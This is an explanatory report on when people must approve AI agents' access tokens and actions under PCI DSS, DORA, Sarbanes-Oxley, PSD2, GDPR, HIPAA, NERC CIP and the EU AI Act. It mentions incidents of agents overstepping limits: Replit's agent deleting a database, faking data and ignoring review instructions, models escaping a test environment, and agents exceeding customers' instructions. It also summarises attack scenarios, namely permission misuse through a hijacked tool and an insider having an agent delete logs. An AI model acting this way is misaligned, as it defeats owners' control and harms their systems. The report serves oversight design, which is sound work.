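When a finance controller refuses to give an agent a payment token it shouldn't have, the access system records the refusal and the agent moves on to something else. No customer loses data and the press has nothing to report, so collections of incidents almost never include cases where the approval step worked, though they sometimes include cases where it failed.

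Suppose 100 companies use an issuance gate, and in one year each company's reviewers stop three harmful requests and miss one. The gate catches 75 percent of harmful requests, but the public may hear of some of the 100 failures and few or none of the 300 successes, and could easily conclude that the gate doesn't work. For the same reason, the five incidents above can show how an approval might have failed or helped, but not how often approvals succeed.

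The failures that become public aren't typical either. The PocketOS and Replit incidents are well known because a founder described the damage online. The AWS interruption reached the newspapers because employees talked about an internal review, and the Salesloft and Vercel incidents became public because the companies had to warn customers. An agent that quietly overpaid a supplier for six months might never be noticed outside the company, and perhaps not inside it. Public cases therefore include too many sudden deletions, where action approval looks strong, and too few slow losses, where it may do much worse.

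Incident databases have the same gaps because they draw on published reports, and they can add errors of their own. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), whose summary is labelled as AI-generated, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. The AI Incident Database covers the AWS dispute better by listing Amazon's rebuttal beside the press coverage, but a reader who only counted entries would miss the disagreement.

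A company can correct some of this bias by including its refusals, and any deletions that someone reversed in time, when it audits its own records. If an investigator finds that four of the 30 payment tokens the controller refused last year would have sent money to a thief, the company has evidence about its reviewers that it could not get from a public database.

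## What financial rules require

A company may have to keep its controller's reviews even if they cost more than they save, because financial rules require people to approve some kinds of access and some payments. The rules differ depending on whether an agent acts for the organisation itself or for one of its customers. A bank that gives its own agent access to a ledger has to follow rules on access control and accounting. A customer's agent that tries to pay from the customer's account is covered by payment law, which in Europe is much stricter about approval of each action.

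### Four sets of rules for an organisation's own agents

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, is an industry standard for organisations that handle payment card data, and card networks and banks enforce it through contracts. New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, binds banks, insurers and other firms that operate under the state's financial laws. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) binds financial firms, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) contains DORA's technical standards on access. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and older securities law require companies listed in the United States to have internal control over financial reporting.

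None of these rules requires a person to approve every token. They differ in what they do require:

| Rules | Do they reach a software account? | What needs approval | How often someone must review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Yes, mainly through separate requirements | Privileges | Every six months for user accounts, at a risk-based interval for software accounts |
| New York, section 500.7 | Yes for privileged service accounts, unclear for others | No individual grant | At least yearly |
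| DORA technical standards | Yes | Changes to systems and security settings | At least yearly, or every six months for critical functions |
| US internal control | Yes, if the account can affect assets or the accounts | Transactions and access to assets, by general rule or one at a time | Yearly assessment of the controls |

### Card data

If an online shop has an agent that issues refunds and can look up customers' card numbers, PCI DSS requires authorized personnel to approve the agent's privileges. An assessor compares each account's privileges with the documented approvals. Because people approve the privileges rather than each token, software can then issue tokens within those privileges all day.

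It is less clear whether this requirement covers the refund agent. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2022) defines an account as something that identifies "an individual or process", which includes software. But the assessor has to check that the privileges match the roles of "the individual", and PCI DSS has separate requirements for application and system accounts, which limit each account to the privileges and systems it needs but do not mention prior approval. The shop could therefore argue that nobody has to approve the agent's access in advance. It would gain little, because management has to confirm at each later review that the access is still appropriate.

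The shop chooses how often to do those reviews, but it must justify the choice in a written risk analysis. It might schedule monthly reviews for the refund agent and yearly reviews for a program that only counts transactions. These duties became mandatory on 31 March 2025.

The PCI Security Standards Council requires appropriate approval for adding or changing a user ID or an "authentication factor". This probably doesn't cover access tokens, though "authentication factor" could be read to include them. The Council applies the requirement to the accounts of employees, contractors and vendors, and its examples of authentication factors are things that prove identity, such as a password or a fingerprint. A fifteen-minute token, issued after the agent has proved its identity, uses access that someone approved earlier.

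PCI DSS is strictest when a person uses the agent's account. If an engineer signs in as the refund agent to fix a stuck refund, management must explicitly approve the sign-in, the shop must document an exceptional reason for it, and the log must attribute every action to that engineer. The agent can use the account without such approval.

Employees could also use an agent to get around limits on their own access. Under PCI DSS, ordinary users may query stored card data only through software that restricts them to the actions their roles allow. An agent that turns any employee's question into a database query would bypass that restriction unless it checked the employee's role each time.

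### New York's and the EU's rules on access

*Access privileges and management*, a section of New York's regulation in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires firms to limit each user's access to what their job needs, review it at least once a year and remove what is no longer necessary. Firms had to have these measures in place by 1 May 2025, according to JD Supra. The section doesn't require anyone to approve individual grants of access. It requires written approval only when one of the largest firms can't block commonly used passwords and its chief information security officer chooses to allow an alternative, which must be approved each year.

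The regulation's wording predates AI agents. *Definitions*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, defines an authorized user as an "employee, contractor, agent or other person", where "agent" has the legal meaning of someone who acts for another. Software is not a person under these definitions, but a service account counts as a "privileged account" if it can perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users can't, such as changing a system's configuration. An AI agent that repairs a bank's live database probably has a privileged account. An AI agent that only creates payments may not, and it is unclear whether the yearly review of "user access privileges" covers it. A bank would be unwise to leave such an agent out of the review, given how much money the agent can move.

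The largest firms must also monitor privileged activity and use a privileged access management system. Such systems often include an approval step, but the regulation doesn't require firms to turn it on.

The EU's technical standards cover software more directly, requiring financial firms to uniquely identify both the people and the systems that access their information. Firms must also decide who is responsible for granting, reviewing and revoking access, and should automate the management of accounts and privileged access where feasible. They may grant privileged access only when someone needs to use it or for a particular occasion. Just-in-time credentials suit this rule well. These provisions do not prevent software from issuing the credential.

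Firms must also separate duties so that nobody holds a combination of access rights that would let them bypass a control. For example, a bank shouldn't let one agent both change a payee's account number and create payments.

The European Commission is stricter about changes. It requires the functions that approve a change to software, systems or security parameters to be independent of those that request it and carry it out. If a European bank used a written policy like the accounts-payable agent's version 7, raising its payment limit would probably count as changing a security parameter. The manager who proposed version 8 then couldn't approve it. In an emergency, the bank could make the change first and have it assessed and approved afterwards.

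The standards refer to independent functions and don't require a named person to decide. A bank might try to use software as the approving function, but it would struggle to argue that the software was independent if the team requesting the change also maintained it.

### General and specific authorization

Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires management to assess each year whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also report on it. The act does not explicitly require separation of duties, but most companies base the assessment on a framework from COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations, which treats separation of duties as part of designing good controls. An auditor who objects that an agent can both add a supplier and pay it is relying on that practice.

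An older law applies more directly to how agents get authority. Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1977, requires companies to maintain controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions and access to assets follow management's "general or specific authorization".

A general authorization is a standing rule, such as permission to pay established suppliers up to $10,000. A specific authorization covers one transaction. The law accepts either, so the eight smaller payments in Thursday's batch can be made under version 7, a general authorization, and the $18,400 payment under the controller's specific authorization. The law also lets the company decide which transactions need specific authorization.

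A company's documented controls can be stricter than the law. If they say that the controller approves every payment above $10,000, an auditor who relies on that control will test whether she did. An agent that paid the $18,400 without asking her would have broken the control, even if the supplier was genuine and the amount correct. The auditor may also want evidence that she examined the payment, which a two-second approval would not provide. A company that wants to rely more on software should change its documented controls before changing the agent's permissions.

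### How US banks restricted their own agents in 2026

Some banks have gone beyond these minimum requirements. On 23 November, Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported that several large and mid-sized US banks had tightened the limits on their own agents after OpenAI's experimental models escaped their test environment and reached systems at Hugging Face and other organisations. The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't say which banks took which measures.

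According to one source, banks are limiting how long agents can run, blocking their access to passwords and records, and preparing to continue operations if they have to shut an agent down. Two sources said banks are restricting agents' credentials and the systems they may use, and separating test environments from daily operations. Banks' existing identity and access programmes are also starting to cover agents.

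*US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, a longer version of the report in Hindustan Times, adds that banks are treating agents more like employees, with defined credentials, permissions and limits. One source said institutions need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it. Banks already had some of these controls and have since tested, reinforced or extended them.

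Most of these measures limit what an agent can reach or how long it can run, which reduces the worst-case loss without adding reviews. The record of approvals implies that people approve some actions, though the source didn't say which. The measures also have no track record against this kind of incident, since the sources said no such incident had yet affected a bank.

In June 2025, BNY had an AI agent that found weaknesses in the bank's systems, wrote code to fix them and then asked a human manager for approval, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. BNY's agents also lacked broad access to company information. JPMorgan Chase was deciding case by case how much access its agents should have.

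### Advice from supervisors

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, published its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* in December 2025. The risks the report lists for AI agents include acting without human validation and exceeding the authority their users intended. FINRA suggested that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to monitor an agent's access and how to track its actions. The report creates no new legal requirements, but FINRA's existing Rule 3110 requires firms to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance. A firm could break that rule by letting an agent handle customer orders unsupervised.

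In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management that cover agents. They address human oversight, testing and monitoring, in proportion to the risk. Guidelines in Singapore don't have the force of law, but the authority can consider a firm's compliance when assessing it. So once these are final, banks will have a practical reason to follow them, even where no regulation requires a particular approval.

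The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank advise governments and don't regulate individual banks. A bank may find their papers on AI useful, but it has no regulatory duty to add an approval step just because one of them recommended it.

### When the agent belongs to a customer

A bank can register its own agent, restrict its credentials and read its logs, but it can't do any of this for an agent that a customer has chosen. Some customers give these agents their banking usernames and passwords, so the agents can sign in as them, just as the clerk's agent signed in to the ledger with her login.

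In October 2026, major US banks were blocking AI agents from customer accounts, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Axios had reported that some agents seemed to go beyond customers' instructions, and that some had contacted banks' call centres. None of the reports confirmed that a customer had lost money. A banking source told Reuters that the activity wasn't necessarily unauthorised, because the account holders had voluntarily shared their login details.

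Charles Schwab blocks attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, its chief executive Rick Wurster said in IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Schwab is developing a connection that would let outside agents retrieve balances and do research, but not move money. Citigroup already allows limited read-only access through approved providers. Both firms rely on limiting access, so an agent that misunderstood its instructions could reveal information but couldn't start a transfer.

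Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI companies to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. The bank is also developing ways to decide who is liable for payments that an AI authorises.

It is unsettled whether a transfer made by an AI agent counts as unauthorized, partly because US consumer law was written for transfers made by people. Under Regulation E, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. An AI agent isn't a person, and the customer may have given it her password only so that it could check her balance. She could reasonably say that she never agreed to the transfer, and the bank could reply that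 she handed over her password.

### Dynamic linking in Europe

European law partly addresses this problem by requiring approval of the payment itself. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), banks must generally use strong customer authentication when a customer accesses her account online or makes an electronic payment. She must prove her identity with at least two independent elements from among something she knows, something she has and something she is. A password plus a confirmation on her own phone would qualify, but an agent with only her password couldn't complete the check.

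Remote payments need dynamic linking, which ties the customer's approval to the amount and the payee. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 sets out how it works. Suppose a customer's agent prepares a payment of €240 to a plumber. The bank must make her aware of the amount and the payee. Her authentication then produces a code specific to both, which the bank accepts only for that payment. If the agent or a thief changes the amount to €2,400 or substitutes another payee, the code becomes invalid and she has to approve the payment again.

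CIBA can send a similar question to the approver's phone, but organisations choose whether to use it, whereas the law requires payment providers to use dynamic linking. Like Santos-Grueiro's final check, dynamic linking can't correct a mistake in the approval itself.

One approval can also cover a batch of payments, but the code must then be specific to the total and the listed payees. For Thursday's supplier run, the code would be tied to the $61,000 total and the nine suppliers. The regulation contains nothing about how the total is divided between them, so the company should check that its bank also fixes each amount. Otherwise an agent might overpay one supplier and underpay another without changing the total or the payees.

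Banks may skip strong authentication in some cases. A customer can authenticate once when creating a list of trusted payees, or a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, and the bank can then exempt later payments. Remote payments of up to €30 can also be exempt, until they add up to more than €100 or number more than five since the customer last authenticated. These exemptions work like pre-approved policies, except that the law sets the outer limits and the bank decides whether to use them.

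Another exemption, which matters more for companies, lets a bank skip strong customer authentication when a business pays through a dedicated corporate system, if regulators are satisfied that the system is at least as secure. A company that sends payment files straight from its ledger to its bank may be using such a system. If so, European payment law may not require anyone to approve the agent's payment on the day it is made.

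The EU is replacing PSD2 with a package that includes a Payment Services Regulation covering strong authentication and open banking. Parliament and the member states reached an agreement in November 2025, and the member states' ambassadors approved it on 22 April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee approved the regulation on 5 May by 50 votes to 2 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026).

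After those votes, both institutions must formally adopt the texts before they are published, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so it can't replace the present rules before 2028, and companies deploying agents now should design for PSD2. Mandatory payee verification under the regulation starts later, at 27 months, according to PwC Legal. It compares the payee's name with the account holder's, which would help with a swapped account number.

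### Payment mandates and agent tokens

If a customer wants an agent to shop for her, she needs a way to give it a credential without giving it her card number. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates for this purpose. A mandate is evidence of what the customer agreed to, and the merchant and payment companies can check it.

If the user is present, the agent assembles a purchase and the merchant signs the cart to commit to the items and price. The user reviews the cart and creates a Cart Mandate by signing it with a key on their device. A wallet or similar service that holds the user's payment details can then release a payment credential for that purchase. The card network and the user's bank learn from a separate Payment Mandate that an agent took part and whether the user was present. The user therefore approves the purchase through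 the Cart Mandate, and the credential is released on the basis of that approval.

If the buyer won't be present, she signs an Intent Mandate in advance. It might allow the agent to buy running shoes for up to €120 by Friday, even while she is asleep. The mandate is a pre-approved policy for one errand. If she forgets to include her size, the agent could buy the wrong size and still meet every limit.

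An Intent Mandate also fits poorly with dynamic linking, which ties authentication to a specific amount and payee. "Up to €120" isn't a specific amount, and the customer may not know the merchant when she signs. In Europe, she may therefore have to approve the final cart unless an exemption applies. Her signature proves what she asked for, but it doesn't by itself satisfy the bank's legal duty to authenticate the payment.

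Card networks issue their own credentials for agents. Visa Intelligent Commerce, announced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a substitute number called a payment token. The cardholder decides when to activate the token and can set spending limits and other conditions. The agent's developer sends Visa information about the purchase so that Visa can enforce the limits. A cardholder who wants running shoes, for example, might allow the agent to spend up to €120 at one shop by Friday evening.

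An ordinary card payment gives the card network the merchant, the amount and the time, but little about the goods. The network can therefore stop a €900 payment to an unknown shop but may still let through a €120 payment for the wrong shoes. The signed cart can supply details of the goods in a later dispute.

### The $18,400 payment under these rules

Suppose the manufacturing company is listed in the United States and pays the packaging supplier from an account at a bank in Dublin. The agent has matched the invoice to a purchase order and is ready to pay. The company's documented controls follow version 7. The New York and DORA rules don't apply to this payment because the company isn't a financial firm, and PCI DSS doesn't apply because the bank transfer involves no card data.

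| Step | Must a person act? |
|---|---|
| Set the agent's payment limits | Yes, if the company relies on a general authorization for its payments |
| Issue the fifteen-minute token | No |
| Approve the $18,400 payment inside the company | Yes, because the company's own control sends payments above $10,000 to the controller |
| Authorize the payment at the bank | Yes, with a code tied to the amount and payee, unless the bank uses an exemption |
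| Assess the controls at the end of the year | Yes |

The controller might have to approve the same payment twice, first in the company's system and then through the bank's app, and she may treat the second approval as a formality. The company could avoid this by having its system wait for the bank's confirmation and record that as her decision, if the bank's screen shows everything she needs to check. If the bank shows only the amount and the supplier's name, she should review the payment in the company's system, where she can see the invoice and the account's history.

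If the company raised its limit to $20,000 and used an exempt corporate payment system, the $18,400 could lawfully leave the account without anyone looking at it that day. Management would have authorized the payment when it approved the limit.

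## What rules on personal data and critical infrastructure require

An agent that reads patient records or restarts servers at a power company may never make a payment, so most financial rules don't apply to it, but other rules do. In the EU, data protection law covers almost every organisation that holds personal data, and the United States has separate rules for health records, the power grid and federal agencies. These rules all require an organisation to control access and to answer for how it does so, though none expressly requires a person to approve each token.

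### What the GDPR asks of access

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. If a French hospital uses an AI agent to remind patients about overdue bills, those duties fall on the hospital. A company that supplies the agent's model and handles the records for the hospital is a "processor" and has fewer duties.

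Under Article 5, the hospital may use personal data only for purposes compatible with those it collected the data for. It may use no more data than each purpose needs, and it must keep the data secure. It must also be able to show that it complies, so it has to be able to explain whatever access the agent had.

Article 25 deals with access more directly. By default, an organisation may process only the data that each specific purpose requires, and this limit also covers how accessible the data is. A billing agent that can open every patient's diagnosis is hard to defend under that rule, even if it never opens one. A team that gives a new agent the whole patient database and plans to narrow its access later reverses the default, which is to start with only the access the agent's purpose requires.

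Article 25 requires a person's intervention in one case, before personal data becomes accessible to an indefinite number of people. A social media profile that is public by default would break this rule, but a hospital would not break it by issuing a token to one agent.

Under Article 29, any person with access to personal data through the hospital or its processor may use it only on the hospital's instructions. Article 32 adds that the hospital must take steps to ensure this for every "natural person" (human being) under its authority. An AI agent isn't a person in law, so neither duty falls on the agent, but the hospital is still responsible for security whether a clerk or a program misuses the records. The hospital's instructions can be general. A written policy that lets the agent read balances and due dates for overdue accounts is an instruction, and software can issue tokens under it.

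Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of cost and available technology, and regular tests of whether it works. It doesn't specify how often to test or which approvals are needed. A hospital could include human approval of an AI agent's credentials among its safeguards, but if the agent leaked 90,000 records, the hospital might have to show that its approvers had examined the requests.

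### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It doesn't generally require a person to approve what an agent does. Issuing a token isn't such a decision, because it only determines which patient records the agent can open. The agent might make one later, for example by refusing a payment plan to a patient who needs it to continue treatment.

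Organisations may still automate such decisions if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law permits it or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the patient can give his side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. That human must look at his case. The employee who approved the agent's token that morning had not seen the case, so her approval does not meet this requirement.

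An employee's final click may not be enough to satisfy Article 22 either. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, if approval fatigue leads the hospital's staff to accept nearly everything the agent recommends, the recommendation may count as the decision, and the hospital could be in breach.

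### What data protection authorities said about agents

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions, questioned common assumptions about human review in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). A person who lacks the time, information or authority to intervene offers little protection. The paper is about automated decisions in general, but the same is true of a person who reviews credentials.

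In *ICO Tech Futures: Agentic AI* (January 2026), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office stressed that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they develop or deploy. The risks it identified include purposes so broad that they allow open-ended tasks, and agents that process more personal data than a task needs. A reviewer can look for both risks in a credential request.

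In February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised that systems holding sensitive data should not be used with experimental agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In effect, it advised against giving such agents credentials for those systems, even with human approval.

### Health records in the United States

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects electronic health information at American hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle it for them. eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, the government's online text of the rule, allows a hospital to give access only to "persons or software programs" that have received access rights under its policies. A hospital's AI billing agent therefore needs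 a grant of access, just as a clerk does.

The rule doesn't specify who grants that access. The hospital must have policies for authorising access and must name a security official responsible for its security policies. More detailed provisions, on granting, documenting and reviewing access, are "addressable", which means the hospital must assess whether each one is reasonable in its circumstances and adopt it if so. If not, it must write down why and use an equivalent measure where that is reasonable.

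A policy that lets the billing agent obtain a fifteen-minute token for accounts more than 90 days overdue could satisfy these provisions. The security official would be responsible for the policy, and no one would have to approve each token.

Other parts of the rule are written for human workers. They cover supervising members of the workforce, checking that their access is appropriate and ending it when they leave. The rule defines a user as "a person or entity with authorized access", but it is unclear whether an agent is an entity. The hospital should still give the agent its own identifier, because the hospital must keep and regularly review records of activity in its systems.

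The rule also requires a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency. A hospital that adopts an issuance gate needs a way to bypass it, because an emergency department could otherwise have to wait for an unavailable approver. If another company runs the agent's model, the hospital also needs a written contract in which that company agrees to protect the records and report security incidents.

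The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed a stricter Security Rule at the end of 2024. According to MeriTalk's *HHS Moves to Boost HIPAA Cybersecurity Protections*, the proposal would end the distinction between required and addressable provisions and require a compliance audit at least every 12 months. Some organisations would also have to be notified within 24 hours when a worker's access changes or ends. Hospitals would lose much of their freedom to choose alternative ways of granting and reviewing access.

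HHS has not adopted the proposal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rulemaking as a long-term action. Healthcare organisations still have to follow the existing rule, as Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) points out.

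The final HIPAA rule that HHS published on 19 November 2026 amends the Privacy Rule and leaves the Security Rule unchanged, according to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026). Some descriptions called it a security update, but the Security Rule revision was still pending then and forecast for July 2027.

By 19 July 2027, the new Privacy Rule will require hospitals to send records to health apps that patients choose, and hospitals will have less freedom to impose identity checks that hinder access. If such an app contains an agent, a hospital may have to release records to software that it didn't select and can't supervise. The human decision is then the patient's request, and she may not have considered what the agent could do with the records.

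### The US power grid

Power companies in the United States must follow security standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and approved by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC's *CIP-004-7* covers access to the computer systems that run the high-voltage grid. Most of its access rules apply to high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems with outside network connections.

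A utility must have a process for authorising electronic access according to need. Once a calendar quarter, it must check that everyone with active access has an authorisation record. At least every 15 months, it must check that the privileges of all user accounts, groups or roles are correct and necessary. When it dismisses someone, it has 24 hours to remove that person's remote access. If someone changes jobs and no longer needs certain access, the utility has until the end of the next day to revoke it.

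Under separate rules, the utility must authorise access to sensitive information about these systems before providing it. NERC's examples of suitable evidence include a record of who received access, when and for what business reason.

These rules govern the standing entitlement, not each credential issued under it. For example, an agent that diagnoses faults in a control centre and renews a fifteen-minute token around the clock would use about 8,700 tokens in a quarter, all under one authorisation.

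An agent may not be able to have an authorisation record at all. NERC wrote the standard to reduce the risk "from individuals accessing" grid systems, and it requires a utility to train people, confirm their identity and check up to seven years of their criminal history before giving them access. A utility can't do most of this for an agent.

If a utility read the standard as barring agents from these systems, the same reasoning would seem to bar ordinary programs that sign in to them. The utility could instead decide that the standard doesn't cover agents because they aren't individuals, but that would exempt some of its least predictable accounts from the quarterly check. The 15-month review fits agents better because it covers all user accounts, but NERC's example of good evidence still compares an account's privileges with the work of the people assigned to it.

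A cautious utility could start with the people who instruct the agent. An engineer who can tell an agent to restart a control server effectively has access to that server, so she should have the training, background check and authorisation that direct access would require. The same applies to an employee who asks an agent to summarise protected network diagrams. The utility could also give the agent's account a named owner and include it in both reviews.

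When that owner leaves, the utility should replace any of the agent's keys that she knew. The standard already has a similar requirement for shared accounts on high-impact systems, where the utility must normally change the passwords within 30 days of a user's dismissal. The utility must also keep its evidence of compliance for three years, so it will need to retain the records long after the agent's tokens expire.

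A coming revision leaves the difficulty in place. On 19 March 2026, FERC approved eleven revised standards that make it easier for utilities to use virtualization, in which software lets one physical machine act as several. NERC's *Implementation Plan* lists CIP-004-7 among the standards they replace. But the final draft of its successor, NERC's *CIP-004-8* (2024), still refers to individuals in its statement of purpose.

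The revised standards take effect in 2028. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the date as 1 April, but the formula it describes uses the start of the first quarter to begin 24 months after 26 May 2026, which would be 1 July.

### US federal systems

Federal agencies select their security controls from a NIST catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Many controls contain blanks for each agency to fill in, such as how often to review accounts and who approves them. Four controls apply most directly to AI agents' access.

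AC-2 requires the agency to decide which types of account it allows, assign account managers and specify the privileges of each account. Personnel or roles that the agency designates must approve requests to create accounts. NIST includes service accounts among the types, so someone has to approve an agent's own account. But AC-2 doesn't require anyone to approve the tokens that the agent later obtains through that account. The agency must also review accounts at an interval it sets.

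AC-3(2), dual authorization, requires two authorized individuals to approve commands or actions that the agency selects before the system proceeds. An agency could use it to stop an agent from deleting a production database unless two people agree. This is a strict form of action approval, and a second agent can't stand in for one of the people. NIST doesn't include AC-3(2) in its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so an agency has to choose to add it. NIST also advises agencies to consider the danger of waiting for two people when public safety requires an immediate response.

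AC-5 requires separation of duties. If one employee may propose a change and another may approve it, an agent that holds both employees' access can do both, which defeats the separation without breaking any individual rule. The agency therefore needs to apply the separation to the agent's combined permissions.

AC-6 requires least privilege, which means allowing only the access needed for assigned tasks. It applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes most agents well. NIST's more recent posts on agent identity build on the same principle.

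### The joint guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the five countries in the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing alliance published official advice specifically about AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate published it jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the five countries' first guide on the security of agentic AI.

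The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also advise asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. Taken literally, this advice would rule out an agent that repairs a live database and probably one that pays suppliers.

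The agencies also give detailed advice on high-impact actions. They note that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, and an agent can move from one kind of work to another. They recommend controls that stop a system intended for low-risk tasks from moving to riskier ones by itself. They would give an agent little access at first, widen it in stages and cut it back after failures.

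The agencies recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact or privileged actions. The agent should prove its identity again before every privileged call, and a central service should check its identity and authority for each request. Any extra rights it needs for part of a job should end when that part is finished.

One of the guide's scenarios shows why a single check at startup is not enough. A company gives a customer-support agent broad access when it starts, and the agent keeps relying on that first decision. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses the old permission to reach account-management functions, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking each request again would have given the company a chance to refuse. Software could do this, since the decision depends on the agent's current authority and requires no human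 judgement.

An agent should be unable to carry out an action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse until a person has approved it. The agencies' examples include system resets, deletion of critical records and sending data out of the network (network egress). They would also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. In one scenario, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. If the system had held the deletion for review, the agent could still have installed the patch without deleting the logs.

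System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Leaving that choice to the agent is risky, as Replit's agent showed when it ignored an instruction to show its proposed changes first. The agencies would classify actions by likely impact, probability of harm and reversibility, but they set no thresholds, so each organisation still has to decide whether a $10,000 payment, for example, has a high impact.

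Some of the advice is hard to apply as written, because an agent may make hundreds of outgoing connections a day, too many for a person to approve one by one. Having a person approve only additions to a list of permitted destinations would require far fewer decisions.

The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and adding a person's approval for high-stakes ones. Agents that run on the same model and read the same forged invoice may make the same mistake, so approval by several agents works best if they use different models or see different information.

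The agencies say that agents should not change their own privileges, and that they should not pass on authority without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and is recorded. One reason is practical. If one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the invoice and a third sends the money, fragmented logs can make it impossible to establish which agent went wrong.

The guide combines two of the three positions. It lets software issue and check short-lived credentials under rules people set, and it has people approve the most consequential actions. The guide doesn't expressly require a person to approve each credential. An organisation could still treat the release of a very powerful credential as a high-impact action and send it to a person for approval, which would create an issuance gate for those few cases.

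The guide has no legal force, and its disclaimer describes it as general material, not legal advice. After an incident, a European regulator deciding whether a company's security was appropriate under Article 32 of the GDPR might still ask why the company ignored published advice from six national agencies.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

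A system's classification depends mainly on its purpose. The high-risk list includes recruitment, assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. An agent that helps keep a European power grid stable may therefore be covered, but one that pays invoices or sends billing reminders probably isn't, even if it holds powerful credentials.

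Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 concerns the system in operation and doesn't mention approving credentials. A trained supervisor who can see what the agent is doing and stop it would go much further towards compliance than a person approving its credentials. The Act requires confirmation of individual results in one area, remote biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

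These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to AI used for purposes on the high-risk list, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in National Law Review, reports that an amending law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

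### The regimes side by side

| Rules | What needs approval | Must a person approve? | How often is review due? | Are software accounts covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No specific grant, but the organisation must limit access and be able to justify it | No, though people can ask for human intervention in some automated decisions | Regular tests of security, at no fixed interval | Yes, through the organisation's own duties |
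| HIPAA Security Rule | Access to electronic health records, under the organisation's policies | Not expressly, but a named official is responsible for the policies | Regular review of activity and periodic evaluation, at no fixed interval | Yes, although the workforce provisions cover only people |
| NERC CIP-004-7 | Electronic access, according to need | Not expressly, because the utility designs the process | Quarterly for authorisation records, every 15 months for privileges | Unclear, because NERC wrote it for individuals |
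| NIST SP 800-53 | New accounts, plus any actions the agency selects for dual authorization | Yes for new accounts, through designated personnel or roles, and two people for dual authorization | At an interval the agency sets | Yes |
| Joint guidance of May 2026 (advice only) | High-impact actions | Yes | Continuous monitoring and regular audits, at no fixed interval | Yes |
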